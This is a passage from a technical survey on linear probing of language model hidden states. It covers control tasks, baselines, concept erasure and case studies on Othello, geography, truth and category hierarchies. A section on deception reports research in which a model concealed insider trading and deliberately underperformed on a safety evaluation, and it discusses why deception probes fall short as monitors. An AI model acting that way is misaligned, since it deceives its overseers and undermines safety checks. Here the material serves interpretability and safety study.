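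Most concepts that interest an auditor are properties of whole texts, which seldom repeat. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new texts, so the control is uninformative. The random labels have to be assigned by something that recurs, such as the topic, author or template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for hidden states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. States from earlier points were more often useful for answering directly, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Measured against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

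A single random labelling may happen to be easy or hard, so it is best to average over several. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used ten.

### Surface cues that go with the label

A probe may generalise well to new texts and still detect the wrong concept. If most of the harmful requests in a dataset are about chemistry and most of the harmless ones are about cooking, a probe that detects chemistry will score very well as a test for harmfulness. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found that a linear boundary could separate scientific topics in all 11 models they studied.

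The first defence is to use matched pairs, in which each positive text has a negative that differs only in the concept. Such pairs are hard to write because other differences can slip in. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fitted a toxicity probe for Gemma-2-2B to pairs made of a toxic sentence and a polite rewording. They traced much of the probe's score to two features in the first layer, one for insults about a person's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. Because both sentences in a pair had the same topic, the probe couldn't use topic as a cue, but it could still use swearing. A probe like this may well miss a politely worded threat.

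Bhandari and colleagues balanced their labels instead. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. Each kind of answer appears equally often with either word, so an answer's length or style does not predict the label. On the original quiz questions, ordinary probes for right and wrong answers scored higher than the balanced probes in two of three models. On two new datasets, the balanced probes scored higher in five of six comparisons. In Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.77 on the original questions to 0.54 on the obscure ones, while the balanced probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so balancing the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

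A more general check is to hold out a whole topic or source and test on it. An ordinary random split cannot reveal that a probe relies on a cue found throughout the dataset. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports in its title that probes trained to predict a language learner's proficiency from an essay do not carry over from one corpus to another.

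### Information that was already there

Even a probe that tracks the right concept may show little about the model if the text alone predicts the label. The standard comparison is a classifier trained only on the text. Tsatsos fits a logistic regression to word counts that give rare words more weight, then repeats this with pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The probe should score higher than the best of these classifiers. In his study the best was the character version, so a tester who uses only word counts may set the baseline too low.

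The comparison is most informative on texts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict what kind of ability a query demands and tests them on 220 deceptively worded queries. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, while baselines using word counts, word sequences and sentence embeddings from a separate model, E5, were each right about 62% of the time. The E5 baseline is useful because it tests whether any good text representation would have done as well.

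An untrained network with the same architecture provides another baseline. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on vectors from a network whose recurrent layers had random weights, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. Judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have added very little. Selectivity was much lower for the random network, at 20.6 compared with 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when it used the random network's vectors.

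### Too many layers, too few examples

Choosing the best of many probes by validation accuracy inflates its score, and scoring the chosen probe on an untouched test set removes this inflation. For example, if none of a model's 32 layers encodes the concept, a probe tested on 100 validation texts will have an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 probes would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but trying several penalties, tokens and datasets adds to it.

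A permutation test then checks whether the final score could be luck. Bhandari and colleagues shuffled the test labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled AUROC reached the real one. Their threshold of p ≤ 0.001 required that no shuffled score reached the real one. With thousands of test examples, a score barely above chance can pass, as an AUROC of 0.53 did in one of their experiments. Passing the test rules out chance, but the probe may still rely on memorised topics or surface cues.

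### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented counts, a tester wants to know whether a model encodes "this request is harmful". The dataset has ten requests on each of 200 topics, and requests on the same topic tend to share a label. The tester trains the probe on eight requests per topic, chooses the layer and penalty by cross-validation within those 1,600, and tests on the other 400. A harder test uses 400 more requests, each on a different topic outside the original 200.

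| Test | Right out of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, familiar topics | 352 | 88% |
| Control with a random label per topic, average of ten labellings | 252 | 63% |
| Probe, new topics | 300 | 75% |
| Character classifier, new topics | 264 | 66% |

Selectivity is 88 − 63 = 25 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the first row is 88% ± 1.96·√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or 84.8% to 91.2%. That formula assumes the 400 requests are independent, but there are two per topic. If the probe got both requests right for 164 topics, one for 24 and neither for 12, the interval calculated from the 200 topic scores is 84.2% to 91.8%.

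The control shows that the probe can memorise topics to some extent, and the drop to 75% on new topics (interval 71% to 79%) suggests that it did. To compare the probe with the character classifier, one counts the requests on which they disagree. If only the probe was right on 76 requests and only the classifier on 40, the probe's accuracy is 9 points higher, with an interval of roughly 4 to 14 points.

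The probe detects harmful requests on unfamiliar topics 75% of the time, about 9 points better than is possible from the wording alone. This is evidence of linear encoding, but the result is much less impressive than 88%.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure changes the vectors until no linear probe can predict the concept from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the concept.

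The proof for a yes-or-no concept has two directions. If the class means μ₀ and μ₁ are equal, a linear score has the same average in both classes. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the scores with that average never increases the expected value of a convex loss, so a constant score does at least as well. If the means differ, logistic regression can improve on the best constant guess. At that guess, where w = 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), where π is the fraction of positive examples. The gradient isn't zero, so moving w a small step in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

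LEACE makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. For two classes its formula comes down to

h′ = h − (μ₁ − μ₀) · [w·(h − μ)] / [w·(μ₁ − μ₀)]

where μ is the overall mean and w the LDA weights. In other words, it measures how much of the concept a vector contains with the LDA probe, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

In the toy model, this moves the means of the true and false statements to the same point, (0.5, 0.25). The four embeddings end up on one line, in the order Peru, France, Italy, Chile. The true statements are now in the middle and the false ones at the ends, so a non-linear rule such as "close to the centre" still identifies the true statements perfectly. A linear boundary between Peru and France also gets three of the four right. This is consistent with the theorem that no linear probe beats a constant guess, because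 the theorem applies to convex losses such as the logistic loss, not to accuracy.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes further limits. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the means, and new data will have slightly different means. Equal means overall also don't imply equal means within subgroups. In chest X-rays, having a chest tube is closely correlated with having a collapsed lung. After He and colleagues erased the tube from the image embeddings, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Because the two were correlated, the erasure also damaged information about the diagnosis.

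### Readable and used

Showing that a model uses a concept that a probe can read requires intervening on the model, for example by erasing the concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of several LLaMA and Pythia language models, and the models' predictions became much worse. Erasing the same number of random directions did far less harm, so damage to the vectors alone does not explain the result. But the erasure may also have removed information correlated with part of speech, as in the X-ray example.

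Palit and colleagues studied the question in more detail in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, for concepts including toxicity and truthfulness. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few features, many of them interpretable. This let them trace which features contributed to the probe's score for a prompt and which contributed to the logit of the most likely next token. Finally, they removed the features that contributed only to the score, only to the logit, or to both.

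| Model and concept | Features removed | Probe score before → after | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | Probe only | 102.5 → 41.3 | 0% |
| | Token only | 102.5 → 101.8 | 100% |
| | Shared | 102.5 → 36.5 | 38% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | Probe only | 41.9 → 29.8 | 25% |
| | Token only | 41.9 → 41.8 | 100% |
| | Shared | 41.9 → 2.9 | 67% |
| Llama, toxicity | Probe only | 0.43 → −0.10 | 0% |
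| | Token only | 0.43 → 0.43 | 100% |
| | Shared | 0.43 → 0.67 | 78% |

Removing what fed only the toxicity probe cut its score by more than half in Gemma and turned it negative in Llama, but never changed the next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms that represent a concept are separate from those that generate the output.

That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. The "probe only" group excludes, by definition, every feature that the tracing had found important for the next token, so it is unsurprising that removing the group left the token unchanged. The shared features are more informative. In Gemma they accounted for more of the score than the "probe only" features did, and for nearly all of it on truthfulness, and removing them often changed the output. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, because information about toxicity might affect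 the output only several words later, by determining whether the model refuses. The table omits Llama's truthfulness probe because it was too weak to be informative, with only 55% accuracy and about 11 features of its own. The study does establish that a large part of a probe's score can come from computations that don't affect the next token, so an auditor who suppresses the score has not necessarily changed what the model will do.

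Steering experiments also show that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a weaker one for changing the model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that made the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. LDA and logistic regression adjust their weights to cancel irrelevant variation, which helps a probe detect the concept but doesn't make steering more effective.

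### What a failed probe shows

If a probe does no better than chance, the reason could be the kind of linear classifier, the texts it was fitted to, the layer, the token or the way the concept was labelled.

The choice of labels is the easiest part to overlook. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes on the Othello network were right only 62 to 75% of the time when the labels gave each piece's colour, but 99% of the time when the labels gave whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent.

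A non-linear probe's success is limited evidence that a model encodes a concept non-linearly. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, small neural networks beat the best linear probe on the quiz questions by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, even with the full training data. But in their balanced task, the probe must judge whether a verdict matches an answer. Even if the model has one direction for "the answer is correct" and another for "the added word is True", a linear probe cannot combine them to get the label, which is positive when both hold or neither does. It can succeed only if the model has already computed the match. A neural network can combine the two directions itself, so it might win even if the model encodes correctness linearly. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out.

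A tester can make a negative result more informative by reporting a confidence interval and by running the same procedure on a concept known to be readable at that layer, to show that the pipeline works. For instance, if a probe classifies 208 of 400 balanced examples correctly, its accuracy is 52% and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 57%. A probe of this kind, trained on this much data, would be of little use as a monitor, whatever else the model may encode.

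## Four cases of concept probing in language models

Researchers have probed language models for the state of the board in a game of Othello, the locations of places and the dates of events, the truth of statements, and membership in categories. The best-known studies of the first three date from 2022 and 2023. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) revisited all three and compared the probes with the baseline described earlier, classifiers that see only a simple description of the input.

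The score of the best such classifier, linear or non-linear, is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and for these studies Garg sets it to 1, a perfect score. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 100%, a probe with 90% accuracy recovers 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 50%, and none of it if the floor is 90%. These values are approximate, because the ceiling may be too high and a better text classifier might raise the floor.

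### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips every opposing disc in an unbroken line between it and another of the player's discs. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game, so a list of the moves does not directly give its current colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a small transformer that takes a list of Othello moves and predicts the next one. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which still uses the model, it has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and 25.3 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained no boards or rules. The researchers used probes to label each square black, white or empty from the hidden states. Non-linear probes did this well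 and linear ones poorly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model with new labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They fitted a linear probe at each of eight depths and tested each probe on 1,000 new games. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes at four of those depths labelled correctly.

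| Probe | Labels | 1st depth | 2nd | 5th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, and a linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37%.

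The labels mattered so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m·p = 1 and white when m·p = −1. If the hidden state holds m and p along two separate directions, black discs lie at (m, p) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0), so no straight line can separate the black discs from the white ones. A non-linear probe can combine the two directions, as one could in Bhandari and colleagues' balanced task.

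A tester who labeled discs as black or white could still have found the linear encoding by fitting one probe to positions with black to move and another to positions with white to move. This would work because, within each group, "black" and "mine" mark either the same discs or exactly opposite ones.

Even the 75% is only slightly better than a probe would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc at random. Averaged over a full game, about 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, so such a probe would get about 73% right. Empty squares are easy to recognise, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer.

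Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the board. They took 1,000 positions, chose one disc in each, and added the probe's direction for the opposite owner to the hidden states. They compared the model's N most likely moves with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Without the intervention, the model made 2.72 errors on average, because it was still predicting moves for the real board. With the intervention, the average fell to 0.10. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 with a more complicated method based on their non-linear probe. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors. The intervention had to cover enough layers to work, possibly because information from unedited layers persists.

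The encoded board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move on, the correct list of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the encoded board late in a game still changed the predictions and reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reproduced the "mine" and "yours" accuracies to within 0.1 points at every depth and found that the probe works even on a single-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labels and found that the board features were very similar across models.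 This similarity is encouraging for finding the same concept in a second model, but all seven models had learned the same narrow task.

A different test gave a negative result. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks and examined how they extrapolated. If a model had learned to base its answers on the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The models didn't do this, although they nearly always made legal moves in the original game. A model's representation of the board can therefore be readable, and even affect the next move, without shaping what the model learns next.

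Garg's floor for Othello is a classifier that uses who placed the disc on each square and how long ago, but no information about flips. It gets 80% of squares right for black and white, more than the 74% of Garg's linear probe. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, recovering 92% of the gap. Garg also compared a linear probe trained on the placement information alone with one trained on both that information and the hidden states. Adding the hidden states made no difference for black and white, but raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours". Since the placement information lacks only the flips, the model must have tracked them to produce this improvement.

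### Places and dates

Latitude is a number rather than a category, so a probe for it is a regression. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compiled three lists of place names, with about 40,000 from around the world, 30,000 from the United States and 20,000 from New York City. They also collected the names of historical figures with their years of death, the titles of songs, films and books with their release dates, and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name, title or headline through the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at its last token. The probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

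The score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A continuous quantity like this one fits the looser definition of Lee and colleagues, which uses a loss and a tolerance, but not the definition of Nielsen and colleagues.

R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table shows R² at 60% of the model's depth, next to the R² that Garg obtained from the spelling of the name alone.

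| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. For the 70B model, they raised R² from 0.911 to 0.926 on world places and lowered it slightly on New York places and headlines. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the fit noticeably, so a location probe may do worse on names in ordinary text than on names alone.

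Gurnee and Tegmark presented these results as an attempt "to extract an actual map of the world", and they raised the main objection themselves. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Peru", all at right angles to one another. A probe could weight each direction by that country's coordinates and place every French town at the centre of France. The model would then represent only which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its labels. A high R² on world places can't rule this out, since much of the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries rather than within them.

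To test the objection, they left one country at a time out of the training data and tried the probe on places there. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. For each place they counted how many of the others had predictions that fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random predictions would give a share of 0.5. These are the results for the 70B model:

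| Dataset | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

If the hidden states encoded only isolated country directions, a probe trained without any Peruvian towns should not have been able to locate one. Errors on world places more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, so the hidden states must contain more than those directions. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the held-out countries lay in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence for a learned geography, because a hierarchy of membership features could produce the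 same pattern. For example, a direction for "in South America" would help to place Peru. The results for dates are much better, and it is fair to describe their representation as a timeline.

Some evidence also suggests that the model uses the information the probe reads, at least for dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights resembled the probe's. In the 7B model, they fixed one such neuron's activation at a range of values and gave the model prompts that named a song, film or book and ended in "was written in 19". In all three cases, changing the value changed the decade the model predicted.

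Another concern is that a place's name can reveal its location. About a quarter of the entries in the world dataset originally had a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", which Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote as "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg's floor, the R² from spelling alone, is 0.61 on world places. The probe on the 70B model scores 0.911, so it explains (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the remaining variance. In New York City, it explains almost nothing beyond the floor. The 70B model's score there is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7B model's score is below it. Borough names and street numbers could explain these scores, so they do not support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

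Beating the spelling floor doesn't settle whether Llama 2 encodes a map. A model that knows only that Lyon is in France would also beat it, because the letters of "Lyon" don't indicate the country. Together, the tests are good evidence that Llama 2 encodes roughly where places are and how regions lie relative to one another, but weak evidence that it encodes anything like coordinates. The training set for a location probe should include places from any country where the probe has to work.

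### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, which the previous section drew on to compare ways of fitting a truth probe, mainly tests whether such a probe still works when the topic or grammar changes. Each of its main datasets consists of statements built from a single template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other versions add "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". The models were again the three sizes of Llama 2.

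Marks and Tegmark used an intervention to decide where to probe. They gave the 13B model a prompt that ended in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and a second one with Toronto in place of Chicago. They then copied hidden states one at a time from the second run into the first and measured how far each copy pushed the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of hidden states had a large effect. They were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The end of the statement was the natural place to look for a summary of the whole statement, so they probed the 13B model at the full stop, in layer 15.

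The table shows how well difference-of-means probes transferred, along with the accuracy of Garg's classifier, which was trained on the same statements but used only the wording.

| Trained on | Tested on | 13B | 70B | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish words with "not" | 96% | 99% | 50% |
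| Cities | Cities with "not" | 75% | 37% | 35% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 7% | 55% | 0% |

The top two rows are the best evidence in the study, because a probe trained only on number comparisons can hardly have learned a cue about Spanish vocabulary. Accuracy within a dataset can be much weaker evidence. Garg's classifier got 97 to 99% on new number comparisons from the wording alone, so a probe trained and tested on such comparisons can provide almost no evidence that it detects anything beyond wording.

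The 7% in the bottom row is far below chance, so the probe was detecting some feature very reliably. That feature was probably whether the first number was larger, which is the same as truth for "larger than" and the opposite of truth for "smaller than".

The failure on negated cities has a similar explanation. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model might also represent whether two terms are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. In plain statements about cities, the true ones are those with associated terms, and in negated statements it's the false ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

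h = average + τ·t + τ·q·a

where t is a direction for truth and a is a second direction whose relation to truth reverses with "not". On plain statements, true and false differ along t + a, so a difference-of-means probe learns that direction. If t and a are at right angles, this probe gives a negated statement a score proportional to τ(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²), measured from the average. When a is longer than t, the sign is wrong and the probe does worse than chance. Training on plain and negated statements in equal numbers cancels a and leaves t.

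In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fitted a model of this form and found the two directions in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. A probe that ignores the second direction could therefore fail on negations in any of these families, and the same remedy should work in each.

The formula also explains why the choice of layer matters. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction separating true from false plain statements about cities was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. They are t + a and t − a, so the cosine of the angle between them is (‖t‖² − ‖a‖²)/(‖t‖² + ‖a‖²), which goes from −1 to 1 as t grows relative to a. A tester who probed an early layer using only plain statements would have found a very accurate "truth" probe that mostly measured association.

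True text can also be confused with probable text. For plain statements about Spanish words, the probability that the 70B model assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of non-factual text. When used as truth probes, these did worse than chance on several of the datasets where truth and probability diverge. The actual truth probes must therefore detect more than probability.

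Marks and Tegmark also tested the directions by intervening, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from plain and negated cities scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish words, and 0.97 in the opposite experiment, which made true statements seem false. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. But the difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor truth probe. They could not explain this result. Changing the model's labels is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

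Their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so we can't tell from the results whether the probe detects what is true or what is commonly believed. This kind of probe also has problems with harder questions, as Bhandari and colleagues found with obscure quiz questions.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why training might produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text will predict the rest better. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. The transformer memorised individual facts in a few steps, and only much later began to separate true from false linearly. The same separation would improve prediction for any model trained on text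 with this property, which makes a truth direction more likely in a second model too, though not necessarily the same direction.

### Deception

A truth probe is not a lie detector, because a false statement can be an honest mistake and a true one can be misleading. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from their definition of truth.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contained responses under simple instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another contained simple role-play. They tested the probes on more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive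 responses.

These are high scores for such a large change of setting, but when deception is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. If 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence.

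Wording is also more likely to reveal the label in tests of deception than in plain factual statements, because a deceptive response often follows an instruction or scenario that calls for deception. Garg found this problem in a related 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. Their probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 Chat with 94 to 98% accuracy, in conversations where a language model had played the user. A classifier given only the text reached 92 to 98%. The model playing the user had written each attribute into its messages, so the probes' scores can't show whether Llama 2 Chat forms a representation of its users. A deception probe also needs to be compared with a text-only classifier, ideally on transcripts in which the deceptive and honest responses are similarly worded.

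### Categories within categories

Gurnee and Tegmark had wondered whether a hierarchy of memberships lay behind their map, such as Tokyo being in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for such memberships directly. They covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, in two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier work on hierarchies by Park's group had used only unembeddings, which limited it to single-token names. Sakata and colleagues used hidden states, so they could include multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth".

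Their probe gets its weights in an unusual way. Instead of fitting a classifier to labels, they approximate the step by which the model itself goes from "Tokyo" to "Japan":

1. Take the hidden state s of the child ("Tokyo") at a middle layer and the hidden state o of the parent ("Japan") at a later one. For Llama 3.1 8B these are layers 12 and 21 of 32.
2. Calculate how each entry of the later vector responds to small changes in each entry of the earlier one. Averaging these derivatives over eight examples gives a linear approximation, o ≈ Ws + b.
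3. Run the approximation backwards from "Japan" to get a direction v among the child vectors, which stands for "part of Japan". The inversion keeps only the strongest 128 to 256 dimensions of W, depending on the model.
4. For a new child, compare its dot products with the directions of all possible parents and choose the largest.

Each level of each hierarchy has its own W, so "city to country" and "country to region" are separate maps. The method computes a parent's direction from the parent's own hidden state, so it also works for parents that were not among the examples. Sakata and colleagues could therefore take examples from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa. To limit the scores to facts that the model had already learned, they kept only the memberships that it got right in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this filter removed about a tenth of the lowest-level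 locations and more than half of the research topics.

To test whether the directions affect the model's output, they subtracted the correct parent's direction from the child's hidden states, added another parent's direction, and checked whether the output then favored that other parent. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, had the advantage of seeing some of the test data in training.

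| Domain | Accuracy, support vector machine | Accuracy, new method | Interventions that worked, multiple-choice prompt | Interventions that worked, sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Research topics | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| People | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Organisations | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Organisms | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

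The probe can be wrong at one level and right at another. It correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish. It also put the Chinese city of Leping in India, though it got the levels above that right.

The last two columns differ only in the prompt. Interventions worked much more often when the prompt was a series of plain sentences with the last one left unfinished, such as "Tokyo is part of". A low success rate can therefore be due to the prompt as much as the direction. This may also be true for Qwen3 14B, which had the worst results with multiple-choice prompts. Its probe for organisms was 76% accurate, but only 12% of the interventions worked.

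Sakata and colleagues then applied the map W from one domain to another, for instance the location map to organisms. For many pairs of domains the accuracy stayed fairly high, but the interventions worked far less often, and for some pairs almost never. They conclude that each domain has its own subspace for the features that affect the output, and direct comparisons of the subspaces showed less overlap between domains than within them. The accuracy is harder to interpret, because a parent and its child may have similar vectors to begin with, and even the wrong map might then preserve enough of the similarity to pick the right parent.

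Their main result is that the directions are arranged in much the same shape in every domain, including how they cluster. They measured the difference in shape between two sets of vectors and got 0.3 to 2.5 for most pairs of hierarchies, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. This comparison is less convincing than the rest of the study because the two kinds of vectors were processed differently. The hierarchy vectors had gone through the inverse map and been rescaled to length 1, while the noun vectors came straight from the model, so part of the gap could come from the processing. Word lists with no hierarchy, processed the same way as the hierarchies, would have been a better control.

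"Part of Japan" is a direction in Llama 3.1, and it affects the model's output. So membership features of the kind that worried Gurnee and Tegmark in the dispute over the map exist in at least one successor of the models they studied. This doesn't rule out that the model also encodes position.

The model learned all these memberships in training. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, studied relations that a model learns only from the prompt, such as "The ball is left of the plane". Their probe maps the hidden states linearly into a smaller space, where the distance between two objects shows whether they are related and the direction from one to the other shows how. The probe worked best at layers 12 to 15 of Llama 3 8B, close to the layer that Sakata and colleagues used. It failed completely on a randomly initialised copy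 of the model. Its scores on the trained model fell as the number of objects grew. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two objects cut the score for the type of relation by over half. A result for short descriptions may therefore not hold for long ones.

### Concept, layer and test data in the four cases

| Case | Choice of concept | Layer | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | "Mine" is linearly readable and "black" is not, although each follows from the other once one knows whose turn it is. | Accuracy for "mine" is 91% at the first depth and 99% by the fifth. | A classifier that ignores flips already gets about 80% of squares right. |
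| Places and dates | A probe for coordinates may be reading country membership. | Fits level off about halfway through the model. | Leaving out whole countries more than doubles the error. In New York City, spelling does as well as the probe. |
| Truth and deception | Truth is easily confused with association or probability, and is different from honesty. | Directions for plain and negated statements agree only in later layers. | Negations and new topics reveal errors that new statements of the same kind do not. |
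| Hierarchies | Each parent has its own direction, and each level its own map. | Middle layers, such as layer 12 of 32. | In a new domain the probe often still reads the category, but interventions mostly fail. |

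## Why models with equal outputs share every linear concept

Yuan and Søgaard had to examine seven Othello models to learn that their board features were similar. In one special case, the outputs alone are enough to show that two models share every linear concept. If both models give every output the same probability after every input, then under a mild condition their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, so any linear probe for one model has an exact counterpart for the other.

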